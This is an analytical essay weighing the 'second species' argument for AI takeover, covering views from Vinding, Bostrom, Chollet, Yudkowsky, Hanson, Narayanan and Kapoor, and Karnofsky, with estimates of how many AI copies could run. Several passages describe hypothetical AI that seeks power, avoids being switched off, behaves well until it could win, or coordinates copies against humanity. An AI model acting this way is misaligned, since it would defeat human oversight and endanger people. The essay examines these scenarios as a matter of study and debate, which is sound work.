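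Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited example. It also has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than perfect play, and science or engineering may have a much higher one. Even in chess, a human rated 700 points below their opponent would win only about 1.5 per cent of the time. In a contest for control, a modest advantage could be decisive if it applied to every move. Understanding the opponent might not help much either, since a club player knows what a grandmaster is trying to do and still loses.

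### Which abilities matter

A calculator is better at sums than any human, but nobody worries about calculators taking over. AI Impacts uses this example to show that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, and that people making the argument have to specify which abilities a species needs to be dominant. Chimpanzees also beat humans on some mental tasks. According to Vinding, they have better working memory and can win certain video games that involve navigating complex mazes.

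Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, but says this doesn't prevent comparisons. A mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses also differ in many ways. Such comparisons work when one side is better at nearly everything, but they are less helpful for a system that is far better than humans at mathematics and far worse at remembering last week's meeting.

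Naming the abilities that bring power is more useful. Carlsmith lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Dung adds in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were superior in some strategically important areas.

Defining the relevant abilities as the ones that bring power deals with the calculator example, but it makes the claim about AI harder to establish. Someone now has to show that AI will do well at winning wars, elections or markets. These depend on many things besides reasoning, so good results on reasoning tests are not enough.

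### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vinding's broader complaint is that people who make this kind of argument switch between two meanings of "intelligence". Sometimes they mean the ability to achieve goals in general, and sometimes they mean cognitive abilities of the kind IQ tests measure. He compares this to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a safer one under criticism, and then returns to the bold one. Each meaning makes some steps of the argument easy and others hard:

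| Step | Intelligence as achieving goals | Intelligence as mental ability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans dominate because they are more intelligent | Nearly true by definition | Needs evidence |
| AI will be more intelligent than humans | This is the point in dispute | Plausible, and already true of many tasks |
| More intelligence will give AI control | Nearly true by definition | Needs evidence |

With the first meaning, saying that AI will be more intelligent means that it will be better at getting what it wants than humans with all their technology and organisations, which is what a sceptic denies. AI may well surpass humans in the second sense, but it is an open question whether this would give it control. The argument looks easy only if it switches between the two meanings partway through.

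Vinding criticizes an essay by Lukas Gloor that adopts Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition of intelligence. The essay puts chimpanzees at 350 on an imaginary intelligence scale, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750. That ranking makes sense for mental ability, but it makes less sense for the ability to achieve goals in general. Einstein probably wasn't better than the average person at shooting hoops, and he couldn't have built a power station alone.

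Vinding shows how much the two meanings can differ by imagining everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. People might improve their machines more quickly, but many machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency couldn't double more than a couple of times. Vinding also notes that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or declined slightly. He concludes that Gloor's reasoning doesn't justify putting the chance of a self-improving AI overpowering civilisation above about one in a thousand.

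Vinding is right about the switch in meaning, but his examples mostly concern how fast the world's total power can grow. A takeover changes who controls existing power, as when an army changes sides, and that doesn't require growth. His better objection is that he finds it extremely hard to imagine one agent gaining control of infrastructure that so many people run together. This objection depends on how institutions work rather than on physical limits.

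The charge also doesn't apply to everyone. Carlsmith says that by "more intelligent" he means better at things like planning, learning and communicating, not better at achieving objectives. So he can't win the argument by definition, and has to provide evidence that these abilities lead to power. Critics who trace human power to culture and institutions dispute that link.

### Whether AI would want power

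Even an AI that could take control might not try. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, said the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk was equating intelligence with dominance. He argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social species with hierarchies, such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, and that orangutans, which are very intelligent but not social, lack it. He also said that the smartest humans are often not the ones who want to be in charge. LeCun expects engineers to design AI systems that resemble a politician's brilliant staff, who serve a less intelligent boss and don't want the boss's job.

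Bostrom agrees with part of this. In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, he says an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation, group loyalty or the other concerns of a social species. But he and Carlsmith think an AI could seek power without any drive to dominate, because power is useful for many other goals. A system with the goal of curing a disease could do more with more money and computers, and could do nothing after someone switched it off. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Orangutans aren't a test of this idea, because they don't make the kind of long-term plans that controlling a government would help with.

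LeCun's comparison with staff also assumes that engineers will succeed in making AI obedient, which the people he criticises doubt. And human staff sometimes replace their bosses. Stalin, for example, rose to power through an administrative post in the Communist Party.

Still, LeCun has found a gap in the simplest version of the argument, and Ngo acknowledges it too. Ngo writes that human success came from a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as from intelligence. He concludes that nobody can predict what AGIs will do without considering their motives, and he worries that his own claims about their goals rely too much on treating them like people.

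Control doesn't always lead to disaster for the weaker side. Humans look after honeybees and mostly ignore plankton. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema*, objects to the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. But the second species argument doesn't require a natural tendency to exterminate. Farmers who clear a forest can wipe out the gorillas in it without any hostility towards them. The weaker species' fate depends on whether the stronger one's plans leave room for it, so the last step of the argument requires a reason to expect AI's goals to be bad for people.

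### Whether intelligence would improve an AI's goals

Bostrom's reason is the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His standard example is a superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a second switch in meaning here. They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability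 to find good means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the AI has general intelligence, it should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as humans do, so it may not keep just any goal. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it may be like a chess program, which has no information about the world beyond the board and so has no way to threaten it. To become dangerous, the program would have to consider the wider situation. They ask why a system that could do this would not also question its goal.

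Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this line between the thoughts it can and can't have is arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider the thought that some things matter more than winning, but it rejects the thought as false by the only standard it has. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would likewise judge which goal leads to more paperclips, and would normally keep the one it has. Häggström allows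 for strange exceptions, such as a case where a more powerful AI might offer it 10¹⁷ paperclips to change its goal and threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find if it refused.

Häggström thinks the orthogonality thesis could fail in one way, if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then feel compelled to obey. He is sceptical but can't rule this out, so he treats it as something that lowers the risk without removing it. Dung thinks even this wouldn't guarantee safety. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motive to avoid it, so a person with no such motive isn't making a genuine moral judgement. Even if they are right, a machine could write excellent ethics papers and still kill everyone, because writing the papers doesn't require making genuine moral judgements.

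Häggström and Dung seem to be right about what is possible, because being able to reason about morality doesn't by itself provide a motive to act on it. Their replies are less informative about what is likely, because both discuss machines with a single fixed goal, and an actual AI system might have several conflicting goals, or none stable enough to protect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people of using the mere possibility of a hostile superintelligence to suggest that one is probable.

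Dung offers some evidence about likelihood from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results. Engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their makers intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks from any reward whatsoever. He cites the philosopher Peter Railton, who suspects that learning to understand the world and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, highly capable systems would tend to have better values than one would expect from the orthogonality thesis, though nothing would guarantee it.

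### What a single case can support

The second species argument generalises from one species, but one case is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible. Evolution, without any foresight, produced humans, whose general intelligence runs on 20 watts and has enabled them to reshape the planet. This makes it hard to insist that no artificial mind could ever have comparable effects.

Getting a probability from one case is much harder. Suppose someone has no idea how often the most intelligent species on a planet takes control, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After one case in which it did, the average estimate rises from 50 to 67 per cent, but the 90 per cent range still runs from 22 to 97 per cent. Even this estimate may be too high, because before humans some other species was always the most intelligent on Earth, and none of them took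 control. Adding nine such failures (an arbitrary number) lowers the estimate to 17 per cent. Someone who thinks a species must reach a threshold of intelligence to take control would not count them. The estimate therefore depends on which species people count, and the human case can't settle that.

Not knowing the probability is a poor reason to ignore the danger. Ngo borrows an analogy from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. People could doubt the message, or doubt that the aliens are hostile, and still agree that humanity should prepare. Ngo warns against applying this to cases where the chance of catastrophe is far below 1 per cent. He thinks a chance that low would probably mean the arguments for worrying were confused.

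The cause of human dominance is also uncertain. Humans have brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Vinding points out that they also learn language, learn readily from each other and cooperate far more within their groups. They walk upright and have skilful hands. Only one species took control, and it has all these traits, so comparing it with chimpanzees can't show how much power greater mental ability would have brought by itself.

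## The view that human power comes from culture and institutions

The human brain has changed very little in the past 10,000 years, while people have gone from stone tools to nuclear reactors. Better brains can't explain that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and credit the difference to improved knowledge, tools and technology. The same observation underlies a general argument against inferring power from intelligence:

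1. A human without other people's knowledge or help is weak.
2. Humans became powerful by accumulating knowledge over generations and by cooperating in organised groups.
3. An AI system doesn't get this knowledge or cooperation merely by being intelligent.
4. So human-level intelligence, or even a much higher level, would not by itself give an AI system power on the scale of humanity's.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Grace's example of a struggling Stone Age genius is invented, but real explorers have starved in places where the local people ate well.

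The second premise fits the difference between ancient and modern humans, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees never made a similar advance. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by human culture but never learns to read. Culture brings power only to minds that can absorb it and add to it, so intelligence must also be part of the explanation.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which is much weaker for knowledge than for cooperation. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, so they start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, though not the unwritten part, such as a technician's feel for an unreliable machine. But training on text doesn't give a system employees, a bank account or the right to sign a contract. People have to grant it these things, or it has to get them by trade, persuasion or theft.

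This conclusion allows that an AI could become very powerful once it had money, staff and laboratories, but it rules out inferring that an AI would control humans merely because it was smarter than them. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that people who compare humanity's future with the gorillas' skip the step from intelligence to power. They need to identify what a machine could accomplish, and then explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

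### Chollet on intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet defended a bolder version in a 2017 essay, later retitled *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. The mathematician I. J. Good had described such an explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design one better still.

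Chollet objects that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, mathematics, computers and science. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," Chollet writes. He argues that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person today.

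Chollet applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He argues that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than themselves. Civilisation may do it, through the work of countless people over a very long time, but he expects that a superhuman AI could no more do it alone than a person could. He also points out that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots help to make better robots, and larger empires can conquer more land. None of these systems has grown explosively, because whenever one part improves, another part holds the system back.

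People who see intelligence as social can still worry about AI. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues also criticize AI developers for treating intelligence as autonomous rather than "social and relational". They call that vision of AI dangerous because it tends to concentrate power and resources in an engineering elite.

### Where Yudkowsky's reply succeeds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His simplest answer is that chimpanzees and mice are also part of larger systems, and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than either. Anyone arguing from context therefore has to explain why context allowed the gap between chimpanzees and humans but would prevent a similar gap between humans and machines, and Chollet doesn't do so in his essay.

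The same history also shows that greater intelligence can take a long time to produce power. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and were foragers for more than nine-tenths of that time. An AI wouldn't need as long, since it would start with written knowledge that the first humans lacked. But anyone who cites humans as evidence that greater intelligence can create a large gap in power should also acknowledge that the gap opened slowly.

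Chollet also argues that if brains determined what people can achieve, those with extraordinary IQs would be taking over the world. Evidence about people can show how much power intelligence brings to individuals, but Yudkowsky thinks it couldn't set a limit for machines. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and it couldn't have contained much complex machinery that others lack. If an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Nearly everyone therefore has the same complex abilities. Because humans all share much the same design, the best of them can't show what a different design could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee couldn't have shown that humans would walk on the Moon.

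This reply succeeds in removing a supposed limit, but it gives no positive reason to think that a mind beyond the human range would be powerful.

Yudkowsky also has to deal with Chollet's claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. Here too Chollet cites the theorem about averaging over all possible problems, and says that human intelligence is specialised in "the problem of being human". Yudkowsky answers with a series of coin tosses. Imagine a program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. It is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. A more general program uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of heads after $M$ heads and $N$ tails as

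$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads as 151/227, or about two-thirds. It can learn any fixed bias, but it starts more slowly. A person is more general still. If the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate settles at a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person spots the pattern and predicts each toss.

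None of these predictors would beat chance over every conceivable sequence, because most sequences have no pattern. The real world has many patterns, so one mind can be more general than another in practice. Yudkowsky's example is that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. This refutes the claim about general intelligence. But it also illustrates Chollet's main point that human power comes from culture and institutions, since about 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme.

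### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's best counterexample comes from Go. People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and its masters learn from teachers and records of old games. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also trained on human games at first. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules.

At first AlphaGo Zero moved more or less at random. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, with a neural network suggesting moves and estimating who was winning. DeepMind then trained the network to match the results of the search and the outcome of the game, which made the next searches better. After three days and about 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

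Yudkowsky writes that no human, not even John von Neumann, could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players, as AlphaGo Zero did. This is a counterexample to the general rule that no individual system can go much further than civilisation, so knowledge that took a civilisation to build isn't necessarily out of reach for a single machine.

But Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake humans in the same way at reasoning or scientific investigation. He argues that human civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

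This assumes that the world is as easy to practise on as Go. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 19 a second. If each game had taken a day, as a quick laboratory experiment might, they would have taken more than 13,000 years. A thousand laboratories working at once could cut this to 13 years, but somebody would have to build and supply them. Go also has exact rules, a clear winner, and a fresh board after every defeat. A general who loses an army can't start again with the same army, and the enemy will have learned from the battle.

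A better learner would need fewer attempts, and could study the results of experiments that people have already done. Some valuable fields are also much more like Go than others. For example, a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near-certainty, which may help explain why AI has overtaken people on some mathematical problems but cannot yet run a company.

Protein science offers mixed evidence for this view. In reply to Chollet's claim that a superhuman AI in the modern world would do no better than a smart person, Yudkowsky asked whether it couldn't solve the protein folding problem. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved one part of that problem, predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. No person could do this, but AlphaFold learned from some 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century and deposited in a shared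 archive.

Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, guided by four young masters. He takes the game to show that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech is a slow way to exchange ideas. That seems right for chess, where one excellent move is worth more than a thousand decent ones, but building a power station involves thousands of jobs that different people can do at the same time. Kasparov also drew on culture himself, having studied more than a century of written chess theory.

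### How much faster thinking would help

According to Chollet, human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physics or biology experiments. He says that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because the researchers would often have to wait for their computers, but that this would still be very fast.

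Simple arithmetic shows what this estimate requires. If thinking takes up a share $s$ of the time a project needs, and becomes a thousand times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/1000}$$

If thinking takes half of a project's time, making it almost instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. If thinking takes 90 per cent, the project goes about ten times as fast, and a fiftyfold gain requires about 98 per cent. This calculation somewhat underestimates the gain, because fast thinkers would rearrange their work to wait less, and Yudkowsky expects them to run smaller experiments. Thinking could plausibly take up a large share of the time in software projects, but it must take up a small share in a drug trial that follows patients for five years. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measured this share.

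Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice is wrong as a general rule. Yudkowsky's counterexample is world economic output, which has grown exponentially for a long time. He broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames bureaucracy, which he doesn't expect to slow a single unified AI. However, economic growth is awkward evidence for the power of a single mind, since it comes from billions of people trading with each other.

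### Hanson on growth through trade

The economist Robin Hanson made trade central to his case against Yudkowsky in a long blog debate in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project might build an AI that improved itself until it could overpower the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson replied that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, most of which any one project has to get from others. A firm that invents a better tool usually sells it and buys the other tools it needs. Improvements therefore spread, and a project that tried to invent everything itself would fall behind the firms that trade.

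Unlike Chollet, Hanson doesn't deny that growth could become explosive. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after they industrialised. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to weeks, and intelligent machines might cause it. But he doubts that one machine or laboratory would keep the gains, and expects the whole economy to speed up.

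However, faster growth would make small leads more valuable. When an economy doubles every 15 years, a three-month lead amounts to about 1 per cent growth. If it doubled every month, the same lead would amount to growth by a factor of eight. Hanson's reassurance would hold at that speed only if improvements spread between competitors in days or weeks, and sellers kept selling even when refusing to sell would give them a decisive advantage.

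Developments since 2008 have partly supported each of them. Several companies now have leading models of similar ability, all of which depend on chips, data and published research from elsewhere, much as Hanson would expect. But he expected progress to come mainly from accumulating specialised knowledge and tools, whereas one broad method of training has produced systems that can write, program and do mathematics. Because of these systems, Chollet's 2017 observation that every AI system was specialised in an extremely narrow task no longer holds.

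### Narayanan and Kapoor on intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. In their 2025 essay, they argue that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use AI. Humans have always extended their abilities with tools, and on this view a more capable AI makes its users more capable too.

The comparison works as long as the AI does what its users want. In the cases that worry Yudkowsky, the AI works against its users, so they can't count its abilities as their own. Even if the AI is obedient, the human may stop contributing anything. A chess player who overrules one of today's best programs will usually make its play worse.

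Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These are good tests of their view because both abilities would bring power fairly directly, and an AI can't practice either one in millions of quick games, as it can with Go. A system that clearly beat skilled teams at both would be strong evidence against their view.

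Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument is about the steps between a new ability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use them, and organisations change how they work. Each step can only happen so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be)" outside the systems. An AI can't remove such a limit by improving its own design. For example, if a bank requires two people to approve every large transfer, a more capable AI would still need both approvals.

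The phrase "and should be" makes part of this forecast a recommendation. The bank's rule limits an AI only while the bank keeps the rule, and a competitor that drops it may be faster and cheaper. An AI might also persuade or deceive the two people. Institutions can restrain a very capable system, but whether they will depends on choices nobody has made yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that abilities don't determine effects, and cite as evidence the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021 for the next five years. Kokotajlo is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with their own view. They call his forecasts about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his forecasts about its social impact mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. This is one forecaster's record, and it shows that social effects are hard to predict rather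 than that they will be small or slow.

*AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too easily from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. The effects may be gradual at first. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't determine what a system could do once firms and governments had adopted it everywhere.

### Taking both AI and institutions seriously

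In a later statement of this view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede far more about the technology. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society.

Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between AI and its effects. They say many AI executives take the potential seriously but give little weight to the obstacles, expecting superintelligence to remove them. They place some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, and these critics see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite group treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit them.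 Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and think few others do.

This position largely contradicts Chollet's claim that an AI could never build a better one. Kapoor and colleagues treat AI that automates AI research as a serious possibility and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. The same distinction limits what we can conclude from AlphaGo Zero. But the rejections are evidence only about the agents tested, and later agents may do better.

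They also don't regard the obstacles as permanent. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Sceptics often stop there, while Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster, for example by simulating some of it on computers. If such reforms succeed, AI's benefits will arrive sooner, but so may its power, because some of the delays that hold back useful systems would also hold back dangerous ones. Kapoor and colleagues would put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks today.

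## The view that machines no smarter than people would be dangerous in large numbers

If human power comes from large groups that share knowledge, machines might match it by forming large groups of their own. Holden Karnofsky argues this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also be dangerous because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

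Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation on Earth and can reach it only through the internet. This would be alarming even though the attackers are no smarter than the defenders. The example avoids the main weakness of the comparison with gorillas because it does not depend on a claim about what greater intelligence would achieve.

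The essay is about who would win such a conflict and leaves aside why AI systems would start one. Karnofsky begins from the premise that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. His conclusion is conditional on that premise, so someone can accept the conclusion while thinking the premise very unlikely.

### How many copies

Companies use far more computation to train a model than to run one copy of it. Karnofsky compares this with the cost of developing Windows and the cost of running it on one computer. After training, the same chips can run copies instead. The number they could run for a year is

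$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{operations used in training}}{\text{operations per second for one copy} \times \text{seconds in a year}}$$

where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Karnofsky bases his inputs on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computation that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, which gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chips could run about 317 million copies for a year. This is the essay's "several hundred million". It is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

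More copies could run at once if training were quicker. *Counting AGIs* (2024), which estimates the first population of AGIs by several methods, assumes that training takes 100 days. Chips that could do 10³⁰ operations in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at the same time.

Both of Karnofsky's inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates by a factor of ten, and both differences increase the number of copies. With her central figures for the computation needed to run each copy and the computation available in 2036, the number falls to about 3 million. Karnofsky says that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his case, because human-level AI would then need a larger training run and arrive later.

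### The same sum with 2026 figures

Estimates for real models can now replace some of these assumptions. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that a leading model of 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train. It uses about 1.3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to produce each token, which is roughly three-quarters of a word. Each parameter in use needs about two operations per token, so the computation used to train the model could produce 500 trillion tokens.

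It is harder to say how many tokens equal one person's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) uses two methods. The first is based on the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. The second is based on tests by the evaluation group METR, in which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That would be 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a working day. A third method, which doesn't involve tokens, assumes that a copy needs as much computation as a human brain, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second.

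| Training run | Basis for the running cost | Operations per second per copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 10³⁰ | His assumption | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Nesov, 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Speed of human thought | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 1.9 million |
| Nesov, 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Software tasks, low token use | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 570,000 |
| Nesov, 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Software tasks, high token use | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 57,000 |
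| Nesov, 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Human brain | 10¹⁵ | 41,000 |

The 2026 figures give about 170 to 7,700 times fewer copies than Karnofsky's. His estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy falls within the range of the newer estimates, but he assumed a training run about 770 times larger than Nesov's. The gap doesn't refute him, because he was describing a future model that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do remotely.

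The computation used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate runs would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030. The number of copies would grow more slowly, because larger training runs usually produce larger models, which take more computation to run. Nesov expects a 2028 model to take 15 times as much training computation as the 2026 one and to use six times as many parameters per token, which would allow only about 2.5 times as many copies.

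This pattern arises because training takes about six operations per parameter for every token the model reads, while running it takes about two for every token it writes. The computation used in training can therefore produce about three times as many tokens as the model read, whatever the model's size. The first population grows with the amount of training data, and Nesov expects new data to run short from 2027.

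But a company also has chips that it doesn't use for training. Denain and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI used to serve its customers in 2025 could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI could already perform. Their 90 per cent range runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The world's total stock of chips is larger still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) looks at Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the supply it counted at the end of 2025. Running a model about a tenth the size of Nesov's, these chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, enough for 60 million to 2.4 billion copies working at the speed of human thought. The low figure is for the very long inputs that AI agents often need. If each copy also used as many tokens as GPT-5 did at its least efficient, the chips could run fewer than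 2 million copies.

One commenter on *Counting AGIs* thinks the world's total stock of chips is the right basis for most purposes, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid every other customer for computing power. *Counting AGIs* uses a smaller stock, because it expects rival companies and governments to keep their chips to themselves. Even so, its estimates of the first AGI population mostly range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, so any single number is a choice from a range of at least four orders of magnitude.

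### From a city to a civilisation

Karnofsky's conclusion requires a population of AI copies in the same range as humanity's. On the 2026 figures, the training chips alone would support a number closer to the population of a city, or to the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, so much of his argument depends on that number growing. He expects the copies to earn money, which would pay for more chips, and to find ways of running more copies on each chip. The copies might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and software engineers, so by "human-level" he doesn't mean the level of a typical adult.

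Costs have been falling fast enough to make large numbers of such machines plausible. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many copies in less than two years.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) discusses the shift towards using more computation when running a model, for example by letting it reason for longer. This shift could reduce the initial number of copies. If the first human-level system needed a hundred times as much computation for each task, its developer could run only a hundredth as many copies. If prices kept falling at recent rates, this would delay a large population by about two years.

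However, running more copies of an AI doesn't necessarily give it more power. Grace points out that the money AI systems earn will probably go to their owners. She also argues that the danger depends on how much of the total thinking serves the AI's own goals. A million copies processing invoices all day are dangerous only if they can stop and work together on something else.

Karnofsky answers that hostile copies would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning. He compares them to people before a revolution, who avoid hopeless attacks on the government but rise up quickly when they see that others will join in. If so, their earlier work would tell us little about their intentions. But revolutions fail when too few people join, so by this analogy coordination would matter as much as numbers.

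### Numbers, speed and quality

A larger population is only one way for a system to surpass humans. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* summarises the speed kind as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, the only kind Karnofsky's argument requires, consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, in the way people think better than chimpanzees.

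A developer with a fixed number of chips can, within limits, run fewer copies of a system at a higher speed. A million copies at human speed do as much thinking as 10,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. The two arrangements are equally good for answering a million letters, but the faster copies are better for a long proof in which each step depends on the one before, because extra copies can't start on step 50 until step 49 is finished. Neither arrangement guarantees the quality of the thinking, and a problem that no human could solve in a lifetime might be beyond both.

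Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" has all three advantages. It consists of millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks. One million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, a range that includes the 50 million in his thought experiment. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts a similar total by the end of 2027, with about a million copies running at 50 times human speed on 6 per cent of a leading company's computing power.

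Both forecasts concern systems more capable than any person, so they describe a stronger threat than the one Karnofsky describes. Amodei adds that the copies, like the sped-up researchers in Yudkowsky's example, may have to wait for physical processes or slower software.

### Whether the copies would be on the same side

Hundreds of millions of copies would threaten humanity as a group only if they wanted the same outcome, it conflicted with what people want, and they could act together to bring it about. Copies of one model start with identical parameters, which makes a shared goal plausible, but copies that share a goal can still oppose each other. If each copy wanted its own user to succeed, two copies could easily end up on opposite sides of a lawsuit. A goal about the whole world, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would unite them much more reliably.

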